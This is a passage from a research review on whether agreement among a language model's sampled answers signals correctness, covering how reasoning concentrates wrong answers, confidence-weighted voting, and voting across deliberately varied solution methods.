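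They would then compute the ratio in the table above for each format and level of difficulty. If the ratio were high without answer options and close to 1 with them, even on equally difficult questions, multiple choice would largely explain the weak results on GPQA. If it fell towards 1 on hard questions in both formats, agreement would be least informative where users most need it. If it stayed well above 1 throughout, the poor results so far would be due more to weak models and direct answers than to a general fault in agreement as evidence.

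The same data could show whether agreement helps users decide which answers to check. The researchers would use half of the questions to choose a level of agreement above which a user accepts an answer without checking it. On the other half, they would count the wrong answers the user accepts and compare that with the number accepted if the user checked the same number of answers, chosen at random.

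## Why wrong answers coincide when models reason at length

Bahuguna left open why agreement failed to identify the questions on which voting was a mistake. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi proposes that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, so its samples can agree on a wrong answer almost as strongly as on a right one. This can't explain Bahuguna's result, because neither model tested was a reasoning model. It matters more for newer models, which usually reason at length before they answer.

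### One model in two modes

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in size, training data and other ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test because the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can run with reasoning on or off. When reasoning is on, the model writes a reasoning section before its answer. To turn it off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning section, which the model has been trained to follow directly with its answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

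Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking and non-thinking modes on three open-ended tests (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Althoubi also ran the same tests on two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. These eight settings, with eight answers sampled for each of 1,171 problems, gave 74,944 samples.

A model still writes out steps when reasoning is turned off. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,674 tokens per problem with reasoning off and 7,066 with it on. On AIME it wrote about 5,000 tokens even with reasoning off, far more than an answer alone requires. The experiment therefore compares shorter working with much longer working.

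Both modes used a temperature of 0.6 and ignored the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. With reasoning off, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) instead uses a slightly higher temperature, which makes answers more varied, and raises the 5% cut-off to 20%, which makes them less varied. The size of any difference between the modes may depend partly on these sampling settings.

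### Measuring how often errors match

Althoubi's measure, the *collision index*, is the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. Suppose five of eight chains for the tower problem are wrong, and three of them answer 700, one 840 and one 980. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to pick a first and a second wrong chain, and 3 × 2 = 6 of them give a match, so C is 0.3.

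As the number of samples grows, the index approaches the sum of the squares of each wrong answer's share of the errors. In the first version of the tower example, six wrong answers each account for a sixth of the errors, which gives 6 × (1/6)² = 0.17. In the second, the answer 700 accounts for five sixths of the errors and 980 for one sixth, which gives 25/36 + 1/36 = 0.72. The model is right 40% of the time in both versions, so accuracy alone would not show this difference.

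### Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on

Reasoning raised the average index for all ten combinations of model size and test, seven of which are in the table. The index can be computed only for problems with at least two wrong samples. Each mode's average covers every problem where that mode met this requirement, while the last three columns include only problems where both modes did.

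| Test and model | Off | On | Shared problems | Off, shared | On, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 21 | 0.374 | 0.457 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 19 | 0.297 | 0.453 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 28 | 0.099 | 0.193 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 12 | 0.139 | 0.274 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 7 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 94 | 0.642 | 0.771 |
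| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 47 | 0.678 | 0.766 |

Comparing the two modes on shared problems matters because reasoning makes a model more accurate. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder than average, and errors on hard problems might match more often in either mode. On shared problems, the index still rose with reasoning on in all nine of Althoubi's comparisons. The tenth, AMC at 32B, had too few problems to compare.

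If the mode made no difference, the chance of ten independent comparisons all rising would be 1 in 1,024. These comparisons are not fully independent, because both sizes answered the same problems. The developers also trained the 8B model to imitate larger Qwen3 models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Counting each test once gives a probability of 1 in 32, which is still fairly strong evidence that the rise is real.

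The size of the effect is much less certain. With shared problems only, the 95% interval excludes zero in three of the nine comparisons, all on multiple-choice tests. For MATH-500 at 32B, the interval runs from −0.021 to 0.311.

On AIME, two wrong answers matched only 19% of the time for the 32B model with reasoning on and 26% for the 8B model. Wang and colleagues' assumption that wrong answers tend to differ therefore holds fairly well on hard questions with many possible answers, although reasoning weakens it.

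Althoubi also counts distinct answers. On the three open-ended tests, the models gave between 43% and 65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off. For example, Qwen3-8B gave 339 on MATH-500 with reasoning, compared with 522 without it. This is weaker evidence than the index because a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give fewer distinct answers, however its mistakes are distributed. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B produced only about 170 incorrect samples on MATH-500, which means many of the 339 distinct answers must be correct.

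The other families mostly fit the pattern. Before running the analysis, Althoubi predicted that on MATH-500 the index would be above 0.45 in every reasoning setting and below 0.45 in every other setting, and this held for all eight settings. On GPQA Diamond, however, Gemma-3-27B reached 0.722 without reasoning, higher than both Olmo reasoning models. None of the models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the evidence doesn't show how strong the effect is in today's leading systems.

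### Fewer problems for errors to decide

How the errors are distributed can decide a vote only when correct samples lack a majority, and reasoning made such problems much rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The drop was largest for the 32B model on AMC, from 31.4% to 4.8%, and smallest for the 8B model on GPQA Diamond, from 47.0% to 33.9%. These shares include problems with no correct samples, which a vote can't get right even if every error is different. The shares also depend on using eight samples, although reasoning would probably still lower them with more.

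Reasoning thus has two opposing effects on the final vote. It makes the remaining errors more likely to win, but it leaves fewer problems on which they can. To see how these balance, it seems natural to compare how much accuracy the model gains from voting in each mode. The results for MATH-500 are:

| Model and mode | One sample | Vote of eight | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
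| Qwen3-8B, on | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, off | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, on | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B, off | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |

Voting gave the 8B model nearly a third of the possible improvement in accuracy whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning on, the model already answered 94.8% of the problems correctly, so it could gain at most 5.2 points, and it gained 1.6, or 31% of the possible improvement. With reasoning off, it gained 5.0 of a possible 15.6 points, or 32%. The gain in points was three times as large with reasoning off almost entirely because there were more errors left to fix. Althoubi had reported the threefold difference as a real effect in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew that claim after making this correction.

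Althoubi concludes that the two effects roughly cancel. That fits the MATH-500 results well, but no calculation separates the two effects' contributions. On the other four tests combined, however, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the non-reasoning models' errors. One likely reason is that non-reasoning models fail some AIME problems on every attempt, and voting cannot fix those errors.

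A more direct test uses only problems on which some, but fewer than half, of the samples were correct. Voting chose the correct answer on 6.7% of these for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Matching errors should cause this gap, but each reasoning setting had only 47 to 107 of these problems, and the difference across all eight settings could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

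### What might make the errors coincide

Both modes use the same weights, so differences in model size, family or training data can't explain the rise in the index. Althoubi also rules out a preference for certain option positions, arguing that such a preference comes from the weights and the prompt, which did not change. This argument is convincing for the open-ended tests, which have no options, but less so for multiple choice, because a model could prefer one position more strongly after long reasoning than after short reasoning.

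Long reasoning may correct random slips but not systematic mistakes. Suppose that with reasoning off, a model answers the tower problem correctly 40% of the time and omits the green case 30% of the time. The other 30% are slips, spread evenly over five other wrong totals. The collision index is 0.30. If reasoning corrects half of the slips, the model is right 55% of the time and the index rises to 0.47, an increase similar to that for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500.

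In this example, 700 has not become more common. It makes up a larger share of the errors only because other errors have disappeared, and the correct answer's lead over it has grown from 10 points to 25. The index can therefore rise while the vote becomes more reliable. Restricting the comparison to shared problems doesn't exclude this explanation, because the model can still make fewer slips on those problems. Comparing the most common wrong answer's share of all samples in each mode would show whether reasoning makes that answer more frequent.

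In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between samples rather than from a steady preference for a wrong answer. On GPQA, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistent share for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the likely cause is better backtracking and error correction, which fits the idea that reasoning removes slips.

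They also found a stronger effect in the opposite direction. When they split each question's samples into a shorter and a longer half, errors were less consistent in the longer half. This does not necessarily contradict Althoubi, because a chain may run long when the model is struggling, whereas turning reasoning on lengthens nearly every chain. The measures also differ. If half of a model's samples are correct and the other half all give the same wrong answer, the collision index is 1, even though the samples are evenly split between right and wrong.

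Forcing a model to continue after it would normally stop also makes its answers vary more. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this by blocking the end of the reasoning and adding "Wait". In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The spread of answers also grew, but they measured it by drawing several answers from the same extended chain, so it does not show whether separate chains make the same mistake.

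Another explanation is that each chain commits to an answer partway through, and the rest of the reasoning rarely changes it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the chains of three open models after each sentence and forced an answer. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, on average near the middle of the chain. For gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the jump came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens.

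For early commitment to make errors match, separate chains would also need to consider the same candidate answers. Scalena and colleagues have some evidence that they do. They compared the sets of temporary answers that pairs of gpt-oss-20b chains passed through on the same MATH-500 problem. The median overlap, the number of shared answers divided by the number of different answers across both sets, was 0.71. For example, two chains that share five temporary answers and have one more each would score 5/7, or 0.71. The comparison was not limited to chains that ended in errors and was not repeated with reasoning off, so it shows how errors could coincide but not that reasoning causes them to.

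The experiment leaves narrowing during training as the most open explanation. Training that rewards correct answers tends to reduce the number of methods a model uses, and Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that it also reduces the variety of wrong answers. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and counted the distinct answers sampled during training. On questions a model had not yet solved, it gave fewer distinct answers than it had in the same number of samples before this training.

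This is surprising because training should teach the model almost nothing directly about such questions. It reinforces samples that score above their group's average, and if every sample is wrong, none scores above it. Song and colleagues infer that the model learns to concentrate on one answer when training on questions it solves, and that this tendency carries over to questions it doesn't solve.

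Reinforcement learning could have narrowed Qwen3's answers mainly in its reasoning mode, even though both modes use the same weights, because the developers trained the two modes differently. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems for the reasoning mode of the largest models. The developers added the other mode afterwards by training on examples of direct answers. The smaller models, including the 8B, then learned both modes from larger ones. The developers kept the randomness of the model's token choices steady or rising during reinforcement learning, but the answers could still have narrowed, because a model can vary its wording and repeat the same answer.

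Researchers can use Qwen3 to separate the effect of written reasoning from that of mode-specific training, because it lets users cut off its reasoning at a chosen length. If wrong answers match more often as that limit rises, the reasoning is probably responsible. If they match just as often with a limit of a few dozen tokens as with longer limits, the training is a better explanation.

### Why weighting votes by confidence does not help

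Althoubi made 280 attempts to counter coinciding wrong answers by giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident. None was significantly better than a plain vote. The weights came from six signals, including chain length and the probability of the answer's tokens, and from a fitted combination of all six. Five attempts had a p-value below 0.05 before correction for the number of tests, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

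The lack of significant results is not strong evidence by itself, because the two kinds of vote rarely differed, which left the tests little data on how they compare. The small number of changed answers is more informative. Weighting changed the result in 1,010 of 65,576 cases, and the weighted vote was right in only slightly more than half of those. If the plain vote was right in the rest of the 1,010, the net gain was about 0.2 percentage points.

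Weighting the votes rarely changes the winning answer. If five samples answer 700 and three answer 1260, the three win only if their average weight is more than 1.67 times that of the five. Few signals differ that much between right and wrong samples for the same question. Some signals mainly reflect the chain's length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, but the AUROC fell to 0.474, below chance, once Althoubi adjusted for length.

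Early commitment could also make confidence misleading. In the fitted combination of signals for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of the answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that after a long chain this probability reflects how firmly the model has committed to an answer, whether or not it is right. The reversal did not occur at 32B, where the signal counted against the answer in both modes. The fitted weights also have no uncertainty intervals, so this evidence is tentative.

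Weighting doesn't help larger votes either. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 512 chains per problem and weighted each by the model's average confidence in its choice of tokens. Across 14 combinations of model and test, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of that of a plain vote.

Discarding chains, which Althoubi did not test, has a larger effect but can either raise or lower accuracy. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings. On 30 problems from the HMMT competition, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9%, or about four problems, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%. Filtering can remove a wrong majority entirely if its chains are less confident, but it gives a shared mistake a larger share of the votes if the model is most confident in that mistake.

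Training can make a model's reported confidence more useful for weighting its sampled answers. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), weighting by confidence raised average accuracy by 1.5 points after training meant to rank samples for the same question correctly. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points after a different kind of confidence training, which had taught the model to report only a few distinct levels.

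In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition problems from three open reasoning models. When the majority vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16 responses, so no weighting of the votes could have selected it. Giving the same model more reasoning rarely overturned the result.

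## Whether agreement across deliberately varied methods is stronger evidence

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tried reweighting votes and found that it does little once most chains share a mistake. Another option is to change how the chains are generated. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains to use different methods but left the choice of method to chance. A tester can instead assign the methods, for example by prompting the model to solve the tower problem by casework in half of the chains and with the extra cube in the other half. If both halves answer 1260, an omitted case can't explain the agreement, so the agreement rules out a rival explanation, as Schupbach's account of robustness requires.

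Assigning different methods to the sampled chains might make the vote more accurate. It might also make a given level of agreement a better sign that the winning answer is right, which is what matters to a user deciding whether to check it. Nearly all the experiments measure the vote's accuracy.

### Sets that differ only in the number of methods

The best-controlled comparison comes from Lee and colleagues. They reused those of their MATH problems for which GPT-5.2 had proposed at least three workable methods. Three models wrote several solutions by each method, and the researchers grouped these into sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions covering one, two or four methods. The mix of methods varies between sets, but a single solution is equally likely, on average, to be correct in all of them.

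They used each set for an ordinary vote, best-of-N, and pass@k. In best-of-N, a separate model scores every step, and the answer comes from the solution whose weakest step scores highest. The table gives the results for sets of 16.

| Model | Measure | One method | Two methods | Four methods | Gain, one to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Vote | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% | 6.8 |
| | Best-of-16 | 67.0% | 70.9% | 72.7% | 5.7 |
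| | Pass@16 | 81.7% | 84.6% | 86.2% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Vote | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 12.4 |
| | Best-of-16 | 46.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 8.4 |
| | Pass@16 | 69.3% | 74.1% | 77.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Vote | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% | 6.4 |
| | Best-of-16 | 72.6% | 76.3% | 78.8% | 6.2 |
| | Pass@16 | 83.9% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 5.3 |

The smaller sets gained about as much, and the 95% interval for the gain from one method to four excluded zero in every case. For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, a vote among four solutions by four methods (45.6% and 66.0%) was slightly more accurate than a vote among 16 solutions by one method.

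However, the one-method sets are an artificial baseline. In ordinary sampling, the model isn't assigned a method, so it may already mix methods and may mostly use the ones it is good at. Lee and colleagues did not include ordinary samples in this comparison, so the gains don't show how much a user would benefit from switching from ordinary voting to assigned methods.

The models also had help from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, and sets with more methods contained more of GPT-5.2's ideas. When GPT-4o-mini proposed its own methods, the accuracy of the vote among 16 solutions rose only 2.4 points, from 67.4% with one method to 69.8% with four. Pass@16 rose 2.1 points and best-of-16 rose 1.2, which could be chance.

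### Why a mixture of methods can win

Mixing methods protects against choosing a bad one. Suppose a model solves the tower problem 80% of the time by casework and 30% of the time with the extra cube, and each method has one characteristic wrong answer. If the tester picks one method at random and draws many chains, the majority vote is right only if the tester picked casework, which happens half the time. If the tester splits the chains evenly between the two methods, the correct answer gets 55% of the votes and always wins. The average chain is right 55% of the time either way.

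Varying the method also raises pass@k, by the same arithmetic. If two chains use the same randomly chosen method, both fail 26.5% of the time, the average of 4% for casework and 49% for the extra cube. If one chain uses each method, both fail 14% of the time (0.2 × 0.7).

Mixing methods can also help when they are equally accurate. If two methods each give the correct answer in 40% of samples and one particular wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote within either method picks the wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, an even mixture contains 40% correct answers and 30% of each wrong answer, so a vote picks the correct one. If both methods give the same wrong answer, it still makes up 60% of the mixture and wins the vote.

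Lee and colleagues' results don't show how much each of these mechanisms contributes. To separate them, researchers could measure how often wrong answers match within a method and between methods.

### Spreading samples evenly

In ordinary sampling, one method often dominates. For *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Wu, Xu and colleagues drew 500 chains from GPT-4o-mini for each of several AIME problems and used OpenAI's o3 to group them by strategy. On every problem, the leading strategy was much more common than all the others combined, often by more than two to one.

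They call this strategy-selection bias and define it as a large enough divergence between the model's choices and an even spread. With m strategies and shares p₁, …, pₘ, one such measure is

D = Σ pᵢ log(m·pᵢ).

D is 0 if the model uses all the strategies equally often. If a model solves the tower problem by casework 90% of the time and with the extra cube 10% of the time, D is 0.37 (using natural logarithms).

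Their remedy, TTS-Uniform, has four steps:

1. Find the possible strategies. Two versions ask the model to list them without solving the problem. A third samples a few chains, merges their identical steps into a tree, and treats sequences of steps that several chains share as strategies.
2. Add each strategy to the problem in turn, and draw the same number of chains for each.
3. Compute the entropy of the answers under each strategy, and discard the strategies with the highest entropy.
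4. Take a majority vote among the remaining chains.

The table compares the accuracy of this vote with that of an ordinary vote, using 64 chains for GPT-4o-mini and 32 for GPT-4.1-mini. The ranges cover the three versions.

| Model | Test | Ordinary vote | TTS-Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AQuA | 89.0% | 89.0–89.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.6–20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 20.0% |
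| GPT-4.1-mini | AQuA | 88.6% | 90.2–91.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 66.6–73.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AIME 2025 | 56.6% | 63.3–70.0% |

TTS-Uniform consistently improves AIME results, by two to five problems out of 30, but variety may not be the cause. The method gives the model a plan before it starts, and one version also shows it examples of good strategy lists. Wu and colleagues did not test giving every chain the same plan. ARI, a rival method that builds each round of computation on earlier results, also reached 66.6% with GPT-4.1-mini on AIME 2025.

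Like semantic entropy, the entropy filter can't detect an error that all the chains share, a weakness that matters more for trust than for accuracy. It would keep casework chains that all omit the green case, and it might discard extra-cube chains that are mostly right but contain scattered errors, which would remove the only evidence against 700. In the one test for which Wu and colleagues report the filter's effect, it raised the number of AIME problems solved by one.

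### When an assigned method adds errors

Even sampling helps the average chain only if the model's habits favour methods it is bad at. Wu and colleagues prove this by ordering the methods from lowest to highest error rate, ε₁ ≤ … ≤ εₘ, and comparing two ways of dividing the chains, with shares xᵢ and yᵢ. Let Wᵢ be the extra share that x gives to the i easiest methods. The difference in average error is then

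Σ εᵢxᵢ − Σ εᵢyᵢ = −Σ Wᵢ(εᵢ₊₁ − εᵢ),

where the sum on the right runs from 1 to m − 1. If no Wᵢ is negative, neither is any term in that sum, so x has the same average error as y or a lower one.

In the example above, casework fails 20% of the time and the extra cube 70%. A model that uses casework for 90% of its chains has an average error of 25%, and splitting the chains evenly between the two methods raises this to 45%. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on six AQuA problems, sampling 400 chains for each. Compared with an even split across strategies, they got more correct chains when 250 used the easiest strategy and far fewer when 250 used the hardest.

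The theorem covers only the average chain, so it doesn't account for any benefit from variety. Judged by the theorem alone, the best policy is to use the easiest method every time. Lee and colleagues' experiment holds average quality constant, so it doesn't measure the harm from using worse methods. In practice, a new method improves the vote only if the benefit of variety outweighs the errors the method adds.

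Whether agreement across varied methods is stronger evidence depends on whether the model can carry out those methods. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions in each response. One copy learned from examples with three different methods, and the other from examples that presented one method in three formats. On problems where Qwen3-4B could already carry out the alternative methods, the first copy was more accurate by 11.7 points. On 30 problems where a stronger model could use several methods but Qwen3-4B could not, the advantage was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 7.5. These figures measure the accuracy of the individual solutions, not of a vote among them.

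A method that works for one solver may not work for another. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted strategies from human and model solutions to competition problems and gave them, one at a time, to two small reasoning models as guidance. The strategies that appeared most often in the solutions were not reliably the most helpful. Case analysis tended to help more when it came from a model's solution, and similar-triangle arguments when they came from a human's.

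Liang and colleagues therefore estimate directly how well a model can use a strategy. If the model solves a problem s times in T attempts guided by that strategy, they estimate its success rate as (s + 1)/(T + 2), so three successes in eight attempts give 0.4. They train a predictor on these estimates and use it to choose up to five strategies for a new problem. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 4 to 13 points for GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. A tester could use the same estimates to leave out methods that would mostly add wrong votes.

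### Varying the question instead of the method

A tester can also vary the prompt in the hope that the model will reason by different routes. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, did this with 12 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They changed the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the wording of the question, or its language, and took a vote among the answers in each case. The table gives the 12 models' average accuracy on 250 grade-school maths problems.

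| What varied | Chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one chain in English) | 1 | 88.3% |
| Order of the examples | 8 | 89.5% |
| Language | 8 | 89.7% |
| Wording | 5 | 91.5% |
| All three | 19 | 92.0% |

Rewording helped most, with the fewest chains. Combining all three variations added only half a point on average and lowered accuracy for four of the models.

Part of the benefit of rewording came from a better prompt. On the larger GSM8K test, the models averaged 87.1% on the original questions and 88.7% when they rewrote and solved each question in a single response. The vote among all five versions reached 90.0%, so that prompt alone accounts for about half of the gain. But when the models saw only a rewritten question, their average fell to 84.0%, partly because the rewriting lost information.

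Only language variation was compared directly with the same number of ordinary samples, and the results differed by model family. Voting across languages beat ordinary voting for two Qwen models but was generally worse for two Llama models, possibly because Llama is much weaker in languages other than English.

Changing the language doesn't necessarily change the method. In one problem, a student has three one-hour classes on each of three days and two two-hour classes on each of two days, for 16 weeks. Qwen2.5-72B answered 160 hours in English and 112 in Bengali because it did not count every day. In the other nine languages it correctly found 17 hours a week and 272 in total, using essentially the same method each time. Lai and colleagues suspect that more varied reasoning brings larger gains but say they have no concrete evidence for this.

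### Training paths to differ

Training could make assigned methods unnecessary if it taught models to vary their approach unprompted. Qian and colleagues rewarded parallel paths that had different openings, which raised the average score by 2 points. That average combines four pass@1 scores, which rose by 1.0 point on average, with three pass@16 scores, which rose by 3.2. The largest increase was in pass@16 on AIME 2024, from 37.1% to 43.3%, but another table in the paper lists 40.2% for what appears to be the same model.

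The reward used in the main results scored highest of seven versions on the same tests, so its score probably overstates the benefit. All seven versions did better than training without the reward, by 1.1 points on average. Using four paths instead of two lowered pass@1 on all three tests that Qian and colleagues report.

With 256 samples per problem on AIME 2025, the model rewarded for taking different paths reached 57.0%, compared with 50.9% for the model trained on parallel paths without that reward. Plain GRPO, which doesn't teach parallel paths, reached 56.0%. The reward may therefore have mostly repaired the collapse into near-identical paths that parallel training had caused. These figures don't measure whether answers became more trustworthy when two paths agreed on them.

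### More accurate votes and more trustworthy agreement

Lai and colleagues found that, among 12 models, those whose answers agreed more across example orders were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87), as were those whose answers agreed more across wordings (0.93). The correlation for languages was 0.49 and could be due to chance. They suggest using agreement across orders or wordings to assess a model's uncertainty without an answer key. But these correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show which of a single model's answers are right.

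*Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence on this question. In its system, GPT-3.5-turbo answers a question repeatedly. If enough of the answers agree, the system accepts the most common one. Otherwise, it pays for an answer from GPT-4. The better agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, the more accurate the system is at the same cost.

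Yue and colleagues found that drawing answers from two sets of worked examples instead of one raised average accuracy by 1.4 points at the same cost. Mixing ordinary chains of thought with short programs that a computer runs worked better still, reaching about 92.9% accuracy at 40% of GPT-4's cost, compared with 93.1% for GPT-4 alone. Adding a second set of examples to this mix made no obvious difference.

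This suggests that agreement is more informative when the model has to change its method than when it only sees different examples. The evidence is not conclusive, because a program does arithmetic exactly, which may make GPT-3.5-turbo's votes more accurate as well as its agreement more informative. Writing a program also doesn't always change the method, since the program can still count the towers by cases and omit the green one.

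Accuracy and trustworthiness can even move in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that a casework chain's answer to the tower problem has a 70% chance of being right. The tester then samples one more chain, using either casework or the extra-cube method, which the model handles badly.

| Next chain | Matches a right answer | Matches a wrong answer | Chance of being right after a match | After a mismatch |
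|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casework | 80% | 60% | 76% | 54% |
| Extra cube | 30% | 2% | 97% | 63% |

The extra-cube chain is usually wrong, so many chains like it would add mostly wrong votes. But if its answer matches a casework chain's, that is much stronger evidence for the answer than a match from another casework chain, because the two methods rarely produce the same error. A mismatch is only weak evidence against the casework answer, since the extra-cube method often fails. The answers would match in only 22% of cases, so this check would confirm few of them.

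The 2% in the table is crucial, and it would be much higher if the model misread the question before choosing a method, because both methods would then start from the same misreading. Ding found that some confident errors recurred across different students' prompts, and models from different companies often share wrong answers too. So different methods within one model are unlikely to fail independently.

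### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares error rates between single-method and varied-method samples at the same level of agreement. To do so, researchers would take questions with known answers and draw two sets of 16 chains for each question, one using a single method and the other using four methods for four chains each. They would then measure how often the most common answer is wrong in each kind of set when, say, 12 of the 16 chains agree on it. If it is wrong less often in the four-method sets, the same level of agreement is stronger evidence when the methods differ.

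Part of that difference could arise because four methods agree mainly on easy questions. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, one-method sets reach 12 matching answers on 700 and are wrong on 140 of those (20%), while four-method sets do so on 500 and are wrong on 40 (8%). A user with one-method sets could raise the agreement threshold until only 500 questions pass. If 60 of those answers are wrong, the stricter threshold accounts for two thirds of the improvement (from 20% to 12%), and varying the methods accounts for the rest.

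The experiment would need two more sets of chains. In one, all the chains would use the same method but follow four differently worded instructions, to test whether new wording alone has the same effect. The other would be ordinary samples, because that is what users have now. An independent judge would also have to check that the chains followed their assigned methods, since a model told to use the extra cube may fall back on casework.

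Lee and colleagues' solutions would be a good starting point because they already form sets that differ only in the number of methods. But the problems they solve all have several methods that a small model can carry out. A full test would also need problems on which the model's methods share a mistake, since these determine how many confident errors remain after varying the methods.
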